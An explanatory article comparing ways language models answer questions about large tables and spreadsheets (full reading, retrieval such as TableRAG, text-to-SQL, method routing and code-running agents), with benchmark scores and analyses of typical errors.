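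Chen and colleagues tested this on real tables averaging 79,000 rows in one benchmark and 62,000 in another. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores were:

| What the model sees before it writes code | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Column names and types | 43.1% | 40.3% |
| Retrieved rows and columns | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Retrieved column names and cell values (TableRAG) | 49.2% | 45.5% |

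The first row mostly reflects tables that exceeded the context window, which counted as failures. The next two rows are more informative. Models did slightly worse when given a selection of rows than when given only the column names, while giving them relevant values added five or six points.

Retrieval also performs worse on larger tables. When Chen and colleagues enlarged small tables to 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, keeping the questions and key contents the same, TableRAG's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 68.4%. *FGTR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, finds that TableRAG's performance drops sharply on tables of more than 10 million tokens.

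### Why did reading win on LongTableBench?

Li and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from RePairTQA. They gave three models 100 questions from LongTableBench, which they describe as a random sample at the 32K length, and found that reading the whole table beat every method of shortening it. The scores are F1:

| Model | Row retrieval | TableRAG | Text-to-SQL | Reading the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
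| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5 | 26.9 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| TableGPT2-7B | 24.7 | 30.1 | 41.8 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.4 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 54.7 |

The questions explain much of the difference. LongTableBench favours short answers, and Li and colleagues dropped some of the queries with grouping or complicated averages. Several of its question types, such as loose matches and irregular numbers, are also hard to handle with a plain query. If Alder's sales appear as "CDXII", a query for sales above 400 won't treat that as 412, but a model can read it. On RePairTQA's long tables, by contrast, 258 of the 336 questions need several steps, such as filtering and then aggregating, and the clean version has the columns needed for those steps.

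The text-to-SQL system may also have been weak. With it, Llama-3.3-70B scored 11 points lower than the much smaller TableGPT2-7B, even though a larger model should generally write better queries.

A more serious problem is that the last column's scores match the benchmark's results for 8K tables in Markdown. Over the whole 32K tier, Qwen2.5-7B scores only 29.4 by reading the table, TableGPT2-7B 29.1 and Llama-3.3-70B 41.0. If the last column does come from the 8K tables, text-to-SQL would probably beat reading for both small models, and reading would lead only for Llama. So the comparison is weak evidence against text-to-SQL. It is better evidence against row retrieval and TableRAG on these questions, because both score below text-to-SQL for the two small models and well below reading for Llama, whichever reading score is right.

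### Can a model choose its own method?

If the best method depends on the question, a system could pick one each time. Wang, Gan and Qi tested this with GPT-4o-mini on two sets of questions. Their system is called TableRoute, but it is unrelated to TableRouter. A "perfect choice" in the table counts a question as correct if any of the methods got it right:

| Strategy | Tables that fit in the window | Very large tables |
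|---|---|---|
| Always read the table | 58.1% | n/a |
| Always cut the table down first | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Always use text-to-SQL | n/a | 69.7% |
| Let the model choose a method | 60.4% | 66.8% |
| Run several methods and pick an answer | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Perfect choice | 69.1% | 77.6% |

On the very large tables, letting the model choose the method was worse than always using text-to-SQL. Running several methods was no better than text-to-SQL alone and cost nearly four times as much. The perfect score can't be reached in practice, partly because it includes answers that were correct by luck.

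TableRoute measures in advance how long a table each model can read before its accuracy may be ten points lower than on short tables, separately for simple lookups and for questions that need sorting or arithmetic. It then gives the model whole tables up to that length, shortens longer ones, and uses a program when the table doesn't fit.

Running a program doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the question. Wang, Gan and Qi examined 200 wrong answers about tables too big for the context window and found that in 52% the first mistake was matching the question to the wrong column or value. For example, a query might add up "Returns" correctly when the user wanted "Sales". *SciTaRC* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific tables, finds that generated code loses accuracy faster than written reasoning as the calculations get harder.

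### Frontier models that run code

The best models of 2026 still benefit enormously from code. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, created a fictional company with 250 customer accounts, 3,000 support tickets and thousands of other records. Agents answered 27 questions about it. One asks, for each of three sizes of customer, what percentage have an urgent ticket open. Some agents could only request records and read them, while others could also process them with Python:

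| Model | Correct with code | Correct without code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra retrieves almost perfectly from long inputs, but without code it failed 19 of these 27 questions. Although each agent tried each question only once, a gain of 16 questions is too large to be chance. Code didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2, so a model also has to be good at using code.

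Gruenbaum and colleagues then wrote eight questions whose answers depend on facts that the obvious record doesn't show. In one, a customer's contract lists a service credit of 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent ticket, up to 15. The customer had such tickets in four months, so the right answer is 15%. A script that reads only the contract field returns 0. The best agent got 18 of 24 attempts right, and running code didn't raise the scores of the two strongest models.

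Real workbooks contain many such traps. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 requests from professionals, along with the complete workbook or CSV file, Python, spreadsheet tools and up to an hour per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon passed the most attempts, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3%. The median pass rate was 19.3%.

These scores probably understate how well the agents perform in ordinary use. The professionals started from tasks that AI models had already failed, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of a task's roughly 11 criteria. An agent with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass 40% of the time.

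Table length doesn't seem to be the main difficulty either. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, or roughly 19,000 tokens at 5.2 tokens per cell. In the four failures that Garre and colleagues describe, the agents missed evidence that was in the file:

- Muse Spark 1.3 found six of nine tenancies. The other three qualified only because of a clause on another tab, and a filter hid one of them.
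- GPT-6 Astra listed three of the eight codes for housebound patients. All three were correct.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet, because the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet.
- GPT-6 Astra said a workbook didn't identify who was handling a product's certification, although another tab did. This is the reverse of fabrication, since the model denied something that was there.

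Loading a workbook into Python in the usual way keeps the cell values but drops colours, comments and drawings, which can cause errors like these. A few more lines of code can list every tab, comment, filter and image, but the agent has to write them.

Other tests also find that agents often make mistakes in deciding what to compute. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), the best agent answered 57% of questions about several databases on the first try. Bad plans or faulty code caused 90% of the failures, and choosing the wrong data caused few. Editing a spreadsheet is harder still, since one change can affect many other cells. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), which tests complete business workflows, Claude Opus 4.6 got the top score of only 34.9%.
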